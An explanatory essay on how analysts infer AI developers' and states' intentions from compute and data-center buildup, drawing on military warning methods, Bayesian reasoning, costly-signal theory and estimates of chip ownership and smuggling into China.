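# Inferring AI Developers' and States' Intentions from Compute and Infrastructure Buildup

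## How analysts infer intentions from preparations

Large undertakings need preparation, and outsiders can often see the preparation before anyone explains its purpose. Intelligence services have long used this to judge whether a rival state intends to go to war, and observers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. Companies and governments are buying hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, building data centers that use as much electricity as a city, signing power contracts, hiring researchers and tightening security. Other governments, competitors and independent researchers try to work out from these preparations whether the builder intends to produce a frontier system (one at or near the most capable level yet built) or something dangerous in particular. But a company that only wants to run a popular chatbot needs most of the same things.

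### Indications and warning

Intelligence services call this method indications and warning. Analysts list the steps an actor would have to take, or would probably take, in preparing for a course of action. They then watch for those steps and judge what the ones they see mean. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo, a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense for 30 years, traces the first such lists to the Berlin blockade of the late 1940s. Grabo also distinguishes two terms that outsiders tend to confuse. An indicator is a step on the list, and an indication is a sign that someone is taking it. For AI, an indicator could be "orders chips on a scale that only training a large model would need", and a shipping record of 100,000 chips would be an indication.

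Drawing up a list of indicators is easier than interpreting the evidence. Grabo reports that studies of warning failures have often blamed poor analysis more than poor collection, because people had the information but misread it. Collecting more information does not necessarily help, since the few reports that matter can get lost among the rest.

Strategic warning comes early enough for a government to respond to the threat, while tactical warning comes when the attack is under way or about to start. A large data center takes a year or two to build, so anyone watching the site can tell well in advance that capacity is coming. But the decision about what to run there can come much later and may leave no evidence outside the building.

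### Capability, preparation and intention

Capability is what an actor could do with what it has, preparation is the work of increasing that capability, and intention is what the actor has decided to do with the result, if it has decided anything yet. A company can own enough chips to train a frontier system but use all of them to answer customers' questions, and a government can be determined to lead the world in AI while having very few chips.

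Military commanders traditionally follow the rule of preparing for what the enemy can do rather than guessing at its plans. The rule is sound for a commander whose troops may come under attack tomorrow, but it is less useful to a minister deciding on export controls or negotiations, who needs some view of what the other side is going to do.

Analysts have tended to put more weight on what they can observe than on what leaders say because, according to an article in War on the Rocks, leaders posture, bluff and deceive, nationalist rhetoric is noisy, and analysts have limited time. A building site is also harder to fake than a speech. But analysts who ignore public statements can miss real intentions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, startled Washington with what it had achieved, even though Chinese media had been profiling the company since 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for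 U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*. Those profiles covered its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but senior officials lacked a reason to take that goal seriously.

Many existing lists of AI indicators track only capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, ties observable developments, such as test scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems, to the questions that divide forecasters. Such a list helps a government judge how close a capability is, but not who intends to build it or why.

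### Compute, and why it is hard to hide

Outsiders can most easily see the preparations that supply compute, the processing capacity behind AI systems. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes compute as specialized chips in massive data centers that train, enhance and deploy models. AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training creates or improves a model, while inference runs the finished model for paying users or for the developer's own work. Many chips can do both, which is a large part of why it is hard to infer a buyer's intentions from a purchase.

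Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the throughput of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, and a chip with twice that throughput counts as two. This lets analysts compare a warehouse of older chips with a smaller hall of newer ones. The unit measures capacity and doesn't show how the chips are used.

Frontier AI requires visible facilities because it takes so many calculations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. The compute behind frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, and two more years at that rate would bring the largest training run to around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

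*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 2.5 million H100s would need 3.25 gigawatts. But chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after two years the same computing power would need roughly 1.3 gigawatts, which is still more than Seattle uses on average.

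Heat also reveals the site. Chips working on one model have to exchange data very quickly, so engineers pack them close together. One current rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data center that does no AI work. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid past the chips and expel the heat through large outdoor machines that are visible in satellite images. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* recounts that Soviet planners faced a similar problem and put their first plutonium complex beside a lake partly so that steam from cooling towers would not reveal it.

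OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and requires about $32 billion in construction and equipment. Building it takes a few thousand workers roughly two years. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this size would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. But Epoch AI also acknowledges that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute once a data center is finished, which seriously limits what they can infer about intentions.

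### The explanations an observer must separate

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which began as articles for CIA analysts, describes how analysts usually settle on the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the information supports it. This tends to confirm what they already suspected, because most information supports several answers. Heuer's alternative, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is to list every reasonable explanation first, assess how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and concentrate on ruling explanations out.

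For an AI buildup the list has at least five entries.

- Commercial service. The owner expects to sell AI and wants capacity mainly for inference, with enough training to keep its products current.
- Competition at the frontier. The owner wants the most capable system, or is afraid that someone else will get it first, and spends heavily on training and experiments. Profit may still be the motive.
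- Hedging. The owner is acquiring the means without having decided to use them. Land, power and chips take a long time to obtain, so waiting for a decision could mean arriving too late.
- A state crash program. A government concentrates chips, money and people under central direction to reach a capability fast, at the expense of other uses.
- Pursuit of a specifically dangerous capability. The actor wants, say, a system for offensive cyber operations or weapons design. It might need much less compute than the largest commercial models.

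A crash program is the possibility that alarms people most, and the idea has official backers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Less dramatic evidence is easy to misread as a sign of a crash program. The US intelligence community's threat assessment of March 2026 concluded that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. A government with that aim could pursue it through a crash program, or by subsidizing ordinary companies and hoping that they win.

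These explanations can overlap. A company may be serving customers, racing its rivals and hedging with the same building. It therefore helps to ask which purpose explains the part of the buildup that the others don't. If customer demand explains nine-tenths of a company's chips, an observer can learn much about its other intentions only from the remaining tenth.

### How much a sign is worth

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence separates one explanation from its rivals. Heuer illustrates it with a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has no diagnosticity, however striking it looks.

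The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing the sign if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then shows how far the sign should move an opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance that a government is running a crash program, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The observer then sees a sign that is three times as likely with a program as without one. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. If the sign were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 10%, even if the sign were a campus the size of a town.

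| Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3% | 4% | 25% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% | 91% |

The top row covers signs that count against the hypothesis, including the absence of something expected. The first column shows why rare things call for caution. Highly diagnostic evidence may still leave a hypothesis improbable, because the result also depends on how probable the observer thought it was beforehand (Crupi et al., 2009).

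Much of the disagreement about AI buildups comes from the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the same construction without a crash program. Several rival explanations could account for that construction, so analysts have to average the probability over them, weighted by how likely each one is. In a hypothetical example, a state running a crash program through a certain company would build a gigawatt campus with probability 0.9. If the company otherwise does ordinary web hosting, it would build the same campus without a crash program with a probability of perhaps 0.05, and the ratio is 18. If it already sells AI to hundreds of millions of people, it might well build the campus anyway, with probability 0.8, and the ratio drops to 1.1.

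Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), describes the same effect with troops moving toward a border. Once an analyst accepts that a large country is at least putting heavy pressure on its neighbor, the troop movements are almost as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion. Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of Bayesian methods, also warns about evidence that might cause a policy instead of resulting from one. The commission's call for an American AGI program, for example, might help bring one about, but it gives an analyst in Beijing only weak evidence that one already exists.

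The natural starting probability is the base rate, meaning how common something is before anyone looks at a particular case. Analysts can roughly count buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and adds that smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw power around the clock. If ten of 500 such data centers were training frontier systems, the chance for any one of them would start at 2%. Finding a sign that is ten times more likely at a training site than at other data centers would raise that chance to only 17%.

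Nobody has a comparable count of intentions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* observes that states were heavily involved in earlier technologies of similar importance, such as nuclear weapons and space exploration, but have been comparatively uninvolved in AI. An analyst who starts from those earlier technologies will think a state AI program fairly likely, while one who starts from AI's record will not. Both starting points are defensible, which is a problem because the starting figure largely determines the answer when evidence is thin.

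In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick reports a replay of the evidence on Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, which started from assumed odds of ten to one against and reached even odds by early October. There were few separate events to correct a bad initial guess. Zlotnick suggested that an analyst in this position might do best to report how far the evidence had shifted the odds. This seems right for AI as well. Two people who disagree about whether a crash program was likely in the first place can still agree that a new data center should barely change either person's estimate.

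Evidence can also be wrong or out of date. When a report may be false, Zlotnick raises its likelihood ratio to the power of the report's reliability. A press story about a secret chip order, with a ratio of 3 and a 50% chance of being true, would raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 16%, while a confirmed order would raise it to 25%. Evidence also becomes outdated when governments and companies change their plans. The developer of one Texas data center cut its plans from seven buildings to as few as three or four, so an analyst still relying on the first announcement would misjudge the company's ambitions.

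### Who watches whom

States watch other states. They increasingly watch foreign companies too, and the DeepSeek affair showed that they need to. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan-Riekhof and Lin, 2026) argues that governments, industries and communities all need early warning of new technologies, because once a technology is released it may be too late to shape its use. Rival developers watch each other because a competitor's chip order affects when its next model might arrive and how good it could be. The public watches through journalists and groups like Epoch AI, which publishes satellite images and estimates of data-center capacity. Researchers designing future arms-control agreements for AI study the same signs from an inspector's standpoint.

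An intelligence service may have informants and intercepted messages, while a research group has permits, company filings and overhead images. Even a well-equipped service cannot see everything. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange updates to the model, which produces a distinctive pattern of traffic that would be one of the better ways to tell training from serving customers. However, *How to Catch a GPU* notes that this traffic stays on the internal network and cannot be seen from outside. Outside observers mostly have to rely on the size of the building and the power going into it.

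## Whether the logic of military warning carries over to AI

Analysts watching an army from outside also see mostly large quantities of equipment, such as trains, trucks, tents and columns of vehicles, but they have often correctly predicted war from these signs. They could do this because military preparations tend to be expensive, specific to one purpose, unlike routine activity, hard to sustain and tied to a date. AI buildups have some of these properties, though usually in a weaker form.

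### Five properties of a telling preparation

In January 2022 Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and denied planning to invade. Three US officials told Reuters, in a report carried by VOA, that the buildup now included supplies of blood. Troops on exercise need fuel and food but have little use for large stocks of blood, which keeps for only a few weeks. Ben Hodges, a retired US general, said that the blood did not guarantee an attack but that Russia would not attack without it. Ukraine's defense ministry disputed the story and suggested it might be part of Russia's psychological warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*, but Russia invaded about four weeks later.

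Stockpiling blood for troops is a specific sign of preparation for combat, and it is unusual in peacetime. Because blood is perishable, the stockpile also roughly indicates when the fighting is expected. Blood is cheap compared with tanks, which hints that an indicator's expense matters less than it seems to.

**Expense.** Calling up half a million reservists or moving divisions across a continent is expensive and takes workers and trucks away from the civilian economy. A government that only wanted to bluff could spend less. AI buildups easily match this expense, since a single campus like the one in Abilene costs about $32 billion. But the owner of a campus can sell what the chips produce, while a government earns nothing from reservists in a camp.

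The logic of military warning fails most clearly for AI on specificity, or how much a purchase reveals about its purpose. Landing craft suggest an attack across water, and a bulk order of anti-malarial drugs suggests that troops are going somewhere with malaria. But a company that wants to run a chatbot and a government that wants a cyberweapon would buy much the same chips, cooling equipment and transformers.

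**Departure from routine.** Armies hold exercises regularly, so analysts look for steps that exercises don't include. If a country's law lets the army hold reservists for only three months in peacetime, keeping them for a fourth is a warning sign. Abnormal behavior is harder to define in AI because rapid growth is routine. With the compute behind frontier models growing about fivefold a year, someone will break the record for the largest cluster most years, and a year without a new record might be more surprising. Some departures would still stand out, such as a government starting to take chips away from private companies that had customers for them, which no growth trend would explain.

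A mobilized army uses up food, fuel and medical supplies that civilians also need, so its government must soon use it or send it home. A data center with paying customers, by contrast, can run for years. But an idle data center loses money, because its chips lose value quickly, so its owner is also under pressure not to wait. If computing power per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, a three-year-old chip does about a quarter as much work per watt as a new one. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data center is idle, though, because one that sells nothing may be busy with the owner's own research.

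In 1945 Japanese intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least 100 days of mostly military traffic on the Trans-Siberian Railway before it could attack Manchuria. By late July the trains were carrying almost entirely supplies and support troops. The Japanese concluded that the combat units were already in place and that an attack could come at any time after August 1. It came on August 8, with no further warning. Observers of AI can similarly estimate when a campus will have power, which gives the earliest date anyone could train a model there. But the owner doesn't have to start then. An army that waits loses readiness and faces worsening weather, whereas a training run can be delayed six months because the researchers want to try something else first.

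### Why some technologies show their purpose

The inference in the Ukrainian example depends mostly on specificity, which varies a great deal between technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, examines 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves, from firearms to satellites. Nearly all are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so that label alone explains little. Vaynman and Volpe instead rate each technology on two scales.

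Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, are developed differently, and are deployed in different places and patterns, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses spread more widely than expensive ones with few uses.

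| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 |

The study is about arms control, but warning analysts face the same central problem. When civilian and military uses look alike, a state needs much closer access to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, the other side will refuse that access because an inspector would learn too much about everything else. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner, where both conditions hold, a "dead zone". States reached almost no agreements there, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no means of verification.

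They predict that AI belongs in that category too, but they did not test it, because their data set leaves out technologies that merely enable weapons, such as microprocessors. They reason that any sign of military use would lie deep in the code, and that states will refuse to show one another algorithms used throughout their armed forces and industries.

That argument is about AI software, but infrastructure does no better on their four tests of distinguishability. The racks look the same whoever uses them. A military model and a commercial one can share most of their development, since one can start as a copy of the other. Deployment is the most promising test, because an armed service might put its computers on a guarded base with no internet connection. But it might also rent space in an ordinary commercial building. Conversion is the least promising, because the owner can change what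 the chips do by loading different software.

These ratings can change, as they did for rockets. In 1962 US intelligence knew where the main Soviet space facilities were but could not tell the space program from the missile program because both used the same boosters and launch sites. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, largely because Washington wanted inspections and Moscow refused them. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching much larger rockets into space from well-known sites, and US analysts could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the two kinds of rocket had become more different as engineers fitted each to its job, and that better spy satellites had little to do with the change.

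The purpose of spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to identify over time. American analysts could identify the purpose of early Soviet satellites fairly well, but a later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

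AI hardware could follow either course. If companies start using one kind of chip for training and a very different kind for serving customers, their chip purchases will reveal more about their intentions than they do now. At present, AI hardware looks more like the satellites.

### Nuclear programs and undecided builders

People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, partly because intelligence services have had decades of practice at finding secret nuclear programs. But nuclear technology is also in the "hard to distinguish" row. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon. A 1963 US estimate called the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program."

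Nuclear analysts have few possible purposes to consider, which helps them infer intent. A country that builds an enrichment plant wants reactor fuel, the ability to make weapons, or both. An analyst can then ask whether the country has enough reactors to need the fuel. Inspectors can also measure the product, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to below 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. There are many more reasons to want a large computer, and a computation has no comparable property that an outsider could measure.

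Inspection is also tolerable when a technology has few uses. Vaynman and Volpe observe that a visit to a nuclear plant exposes little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. An AI company would have much more to lose, because an inspector with enough access to establish what a cluster was doing might also see the model itself, which the company may regard as its most valuable property.

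Even analysts with good access may find no decision, because the government may not have made one. A country with a large civilian nuclear program has some capacity to make weapons, called nuclear latency, whether or not it wants them. A CIA report warned in 1957 that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little further investment to begin a weapons program. In nuclear hedging, a government deliberately acquires most of what a bomb requires but puts off deciding whether to build one, perhaps for good. Its ministers may disagree about what they would do in a crisis, or may never have discussed it.

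There is no yes-or-no answer to whether such a government intends to build a bomb, and even a spy in the cabinet room could not find one, because the cabinet has not decided. It is more useful to ask how long the government would need to build one once it had decided, and what might lead it to decide.

The same is true of a company that builds a campus as a hedge, except that the company can move faster. A state that turns a civilian nuclear program toward weapons still has to enrich its uranium further and build a working weapon, and inspectors may notice either step. A company can move chips from serving customers to a training run within days if the connections between the chips are fast enough. The run may take months, but the building will look much the same from outside.

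Intentions can also change after an analyst has read them correctly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, calls this the type shift problem. Most theories of signaling assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can achieve more. A data center campus may operate for many years, so the people who approved it for one purpose may not be the ones who later decide how to use it.

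### When a high price reveals something

The theory of costly signals formalizes the idea that costly actions show what someone wants. Suppose two governments look alike from outside, but only one is willing to fight. Both have a reason to claim that they would, so the claim is weak evidence. An action can distinguish them if the willing government would take it despite the cost and the unwilling one probably would not. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) builds on this test and sorts signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the size of the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

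CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the resulting four types to AI in a 2023 brief called *Decoding Intentions*.

| Type | When the sender pays | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only after breaking its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Licensing requirements for algorithms; large testing facilities |
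| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting tools for chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can earn them back by keeping its word | More interpretable models; commitments to help develop AI standards |

One action can combine several types of costly signal. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Building the base is a sunk cost, and guarding and maintaining it are installment costs. In Quek's experiments, all four types made signals more credible to people when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

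In a case study of how companies release language models, the CSET brief describes Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. The brief counts the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up revenue. A company interested only in sales would have been less likely to wait, so the delay was some evidence of other motives.

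Most of these examples are ways for a company or government to show restraint on purpose. A data center is different because its owner builds it to use it and would often prefer that rivals learned nothing. CSET notes that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. The chip-accounting tools are especially relevant because an owner who let outsiders track its chip use would be providing information that satellite images lack, and accepting a continuing expense to do so.

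Without such tools, observers are tempted to treat the price of the campus as the signal. A little algebra shows why this goes wrong. Let C be the cost of a campus and V the commercial return its owner expects from it. Let S be the extra value that some owners place on a strategic aim, such as reaching AGI before a rival country does. A purely commercial owner builds if V is greater than C, and an owner who also has the strategic aim builds if V + S is greater than C. The campus separates the two only when

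V < C < V + S

Suppose a campus costs $32 billion and has two possible owners, one seeking only profit and the other also pursuing a strategic aim it values at $15 billion. If the expected commercial return is $40 billion, either owner would build, so an observer can't infer the owner's aims from the construction. If the return is $20 billion, only the strategic owner would build. If the cost is instead $64 billion and the expected return $80 billion, either owner would again build, so the observer learns nothing about the owner's aims even though the campus costs twice as much.

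An actor reveals its intent by the loss it is willing to take. Mobilization is informative because reservists in a camp bring in no revenue, so V is close to zero and nearly the whole expense needs some other explanation. AI spending usually comes with a plausible business plan, so an observer has to subtract the value of that plan before inferring intent from the rest.

The subtraction is difficult because V is the return the owner expected when it decided to build, which may be very different from what an outsider thinks reasonable. An overconfident chief executive who expects $40 billion from a campus that will earn $20 billion would seem to have a secret strategic aim to an analyst who forecasts the return correctly. Subsidies also complicate the estimate, because a government that pays part of the cost can make a campus worthwhile for a company with no strategic aims. The subsidy is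 then evidence about the government but little evidence about the company.

Even when a buildup clearly loses money, observers may not be able to infer its owner's aim from the loss. Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem in which, if powerful AI brings enormous wealth or military advantage, sums that seem huge today may look trivial by comparison. They use this to explain why an aggressive state could afford to fake restraint. The same problem makes the purpose of a buildup harder to infer, since an owner hoping for a very profitable monopoly and one hoping for military dominance might both accept ten years of losses.

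### What survives of the method

The best argument for applying the logic of military warning to AI is that frontier systems have requirements that are hard to avoid. They need an enormous number of chips, and the buildings and power for those chips take longer to arrange than most armies take to mobilize. The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs a large share of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A state that wanted a frontier system would probably be noticed because it would have to get a very large quantity of a few products from a few companies, whereas an army can draw on thousands of suppliers of food, fuel and trucks.

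This makes compute similar to the blood in Hodges's remark, because a lack of it rules out a good deal, although having it guarantees nothing. An observer who can establish that a government controls only a few thousand advanced chips can be fairly confident that it will not train a frontier system this year, even without knowing its intentions.

But this conclusion is mostly about capability and timing, and it does not cover smaller systems built for one dangerous purpose. It also assumes that the observer has found most of the chips and that developers cannot manage with far fewer. Both assumptions are disputable.

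The case against the method is that every part of an AI buildup has an ordinary commercial explanation, and that the choices that would reveal its purpose are made in software, late or not at all. It is also harder to tell whose intentions the buildup reflects. In military warning, the general who moves the troops works for the government that will decide on war. With AI, a company usually builds the campus, while foreign governments worry mainly about what the company's own government might do with it. CSET warns that the company and its government may want different things. Observers do not always distinguish between them. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

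A defender of the method can reply that military analysts have always faced innocent explanations, since most troop movements are exercises and most rail traffic is freight. The analysts coped by giving less weight to most of what they saw and looking for the few signs that an innocent explanation could not account for. In AI, the equivalent would be behavior that costs a commercial owner money, such as turning away paying customers to free up chips or accepting security rules so strict that they slow the company's own engineers. For arms control, Vaynman and Volpe suggest falling back further, to watching what states do with a technology instead of what they possess, though they concede that this may mean finding out after the damage is done.

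The reply is good, and it probably describes the only way to get evidence of intent from a buildup. But it is less useful when the innocent activity is large. A company with two million H100-equivalents could set aside the 100,000 or so that xAI used for Grok 4 by reassigning 5% of its fleet, and a bad sales forecast could easily leave a gap of the same size. A smaller developer, or a state with few chips to spare, would have to give up something whose absence outsiders might notice.

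## Buying and stockpiling chips

An observer has to know roughly how many chips a developer or state has before they can notice what it is giving up. Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so outsiders work from sellers' accounts, trade and procurement records, press reports and criminal cases. They can identify the owners of most of the world's compute, but seldom the owners' reasons for buying it. Since 2022, US export controls have given Chinese companies a reason to hoard chips whatever they plan to run on them.

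### How outsiders count chips

Most counts of AI chips start with the sellers. *AI Chip Owners*, a public data set from Epoch AI, estimates total sales of the leading AI chips from manufacturers' statements to investors, industry analysts' publications and press reports. It then divides the chips among owners, using evidence such as company disclosures and news of large purchases. Because each input is uncertain, Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for every input, and uses the spread of the results to give a range. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit calculations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million.

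Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, or about a million. Researchers can therefore assign more than three-quarters of the total to a named company or to China. The remaining 4 to 5 million belong to xAI and a mixed group of others that Epoch AI cannot fully break down, so a hidden owner could have roughly that many at most.

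These counts go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) appeared in January, and by April Epoch AI's figures implied about 20 million H100 equivalents. The total in late 2026 must be much higher still.

The company that owns chips is also often not the one using them. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, but it rents nearly all of them from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies, so a list of owners would make it look like a minor participant. Google uses its 5 million H100-equivalents for its own AI laboratory and its search and advertising businesses, and also rents them to outside customers, but it doesn't publish how much goes to each.

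Sellers' accounts can also mislead about when chips are put to use and where they go. A chip company records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use for months. Nvidia reports revenue by billing location. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* points out that in the year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing location but less than 2% by shipments. An analyst who relied on the billing figures would greatly overestimate Singapore's buildup.

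Procurement records cover far fewer chips, but they often name the buyer and its stated purpose. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, examined Chinese government documents from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. C4ADS also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. It thinks these findings almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

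The stated purposes are mundane. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists four A100s, a chip older than the H100, for a communications management platform at a state-owned institute. Shanghai Maritime University sought two data-center chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. A buyer can misstate its purpose, but four A100s are too few to train a frontier system. Such small purchases matter more if the buyer wants a narrow and dangerous system, because a research group could adapt an existing model with a handful of chips.

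AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes another such purchase, found by Reuters reporters in October 2026, by a university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army. The purchase is good evidence that chips get past US controls and that researchers close to the Chinese military want good chips, as they surely would in any case. It is weak evidence of a crash program, because the managers of one would have little reason to disclose their orders in a public database.

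### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips that reached China in breach of US controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. To estimate how many left legitimate sellers, they added up the cases in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. To estimate how many reached buyers, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 they assumed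 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors.

| Estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From chips leaving legitimate sellers | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend most on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been found, the true number is 1 million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

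Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, which Epoch AI's model allows for.

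The two estimates share some cases and rely on the same kind of journalism, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Still, earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk fall in a similar range. It seems safe to say that smuggling added hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to China's supply but left it far below the American total.

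Buying smuggled chips doesn't necessarily reveal more about intent than buying lawful ones. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but a company with impatient customers will pay that much. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and one broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances.

### Three rounds of stockpiling

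The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with each set of rules, first the H800 and then the H20. Chinese buyers could see that chips they could buy legally one year might be banned the next.

The largest rush for which there are good numbers was for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that US officials hinted at controls for nine months before announcing them in December 2024, and that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung during that time. In the month between the announcement and the controls taking effect, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled another 7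 million. The deadline is enough to explain this roughly tenfold rise in the rate of buying. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would supply about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

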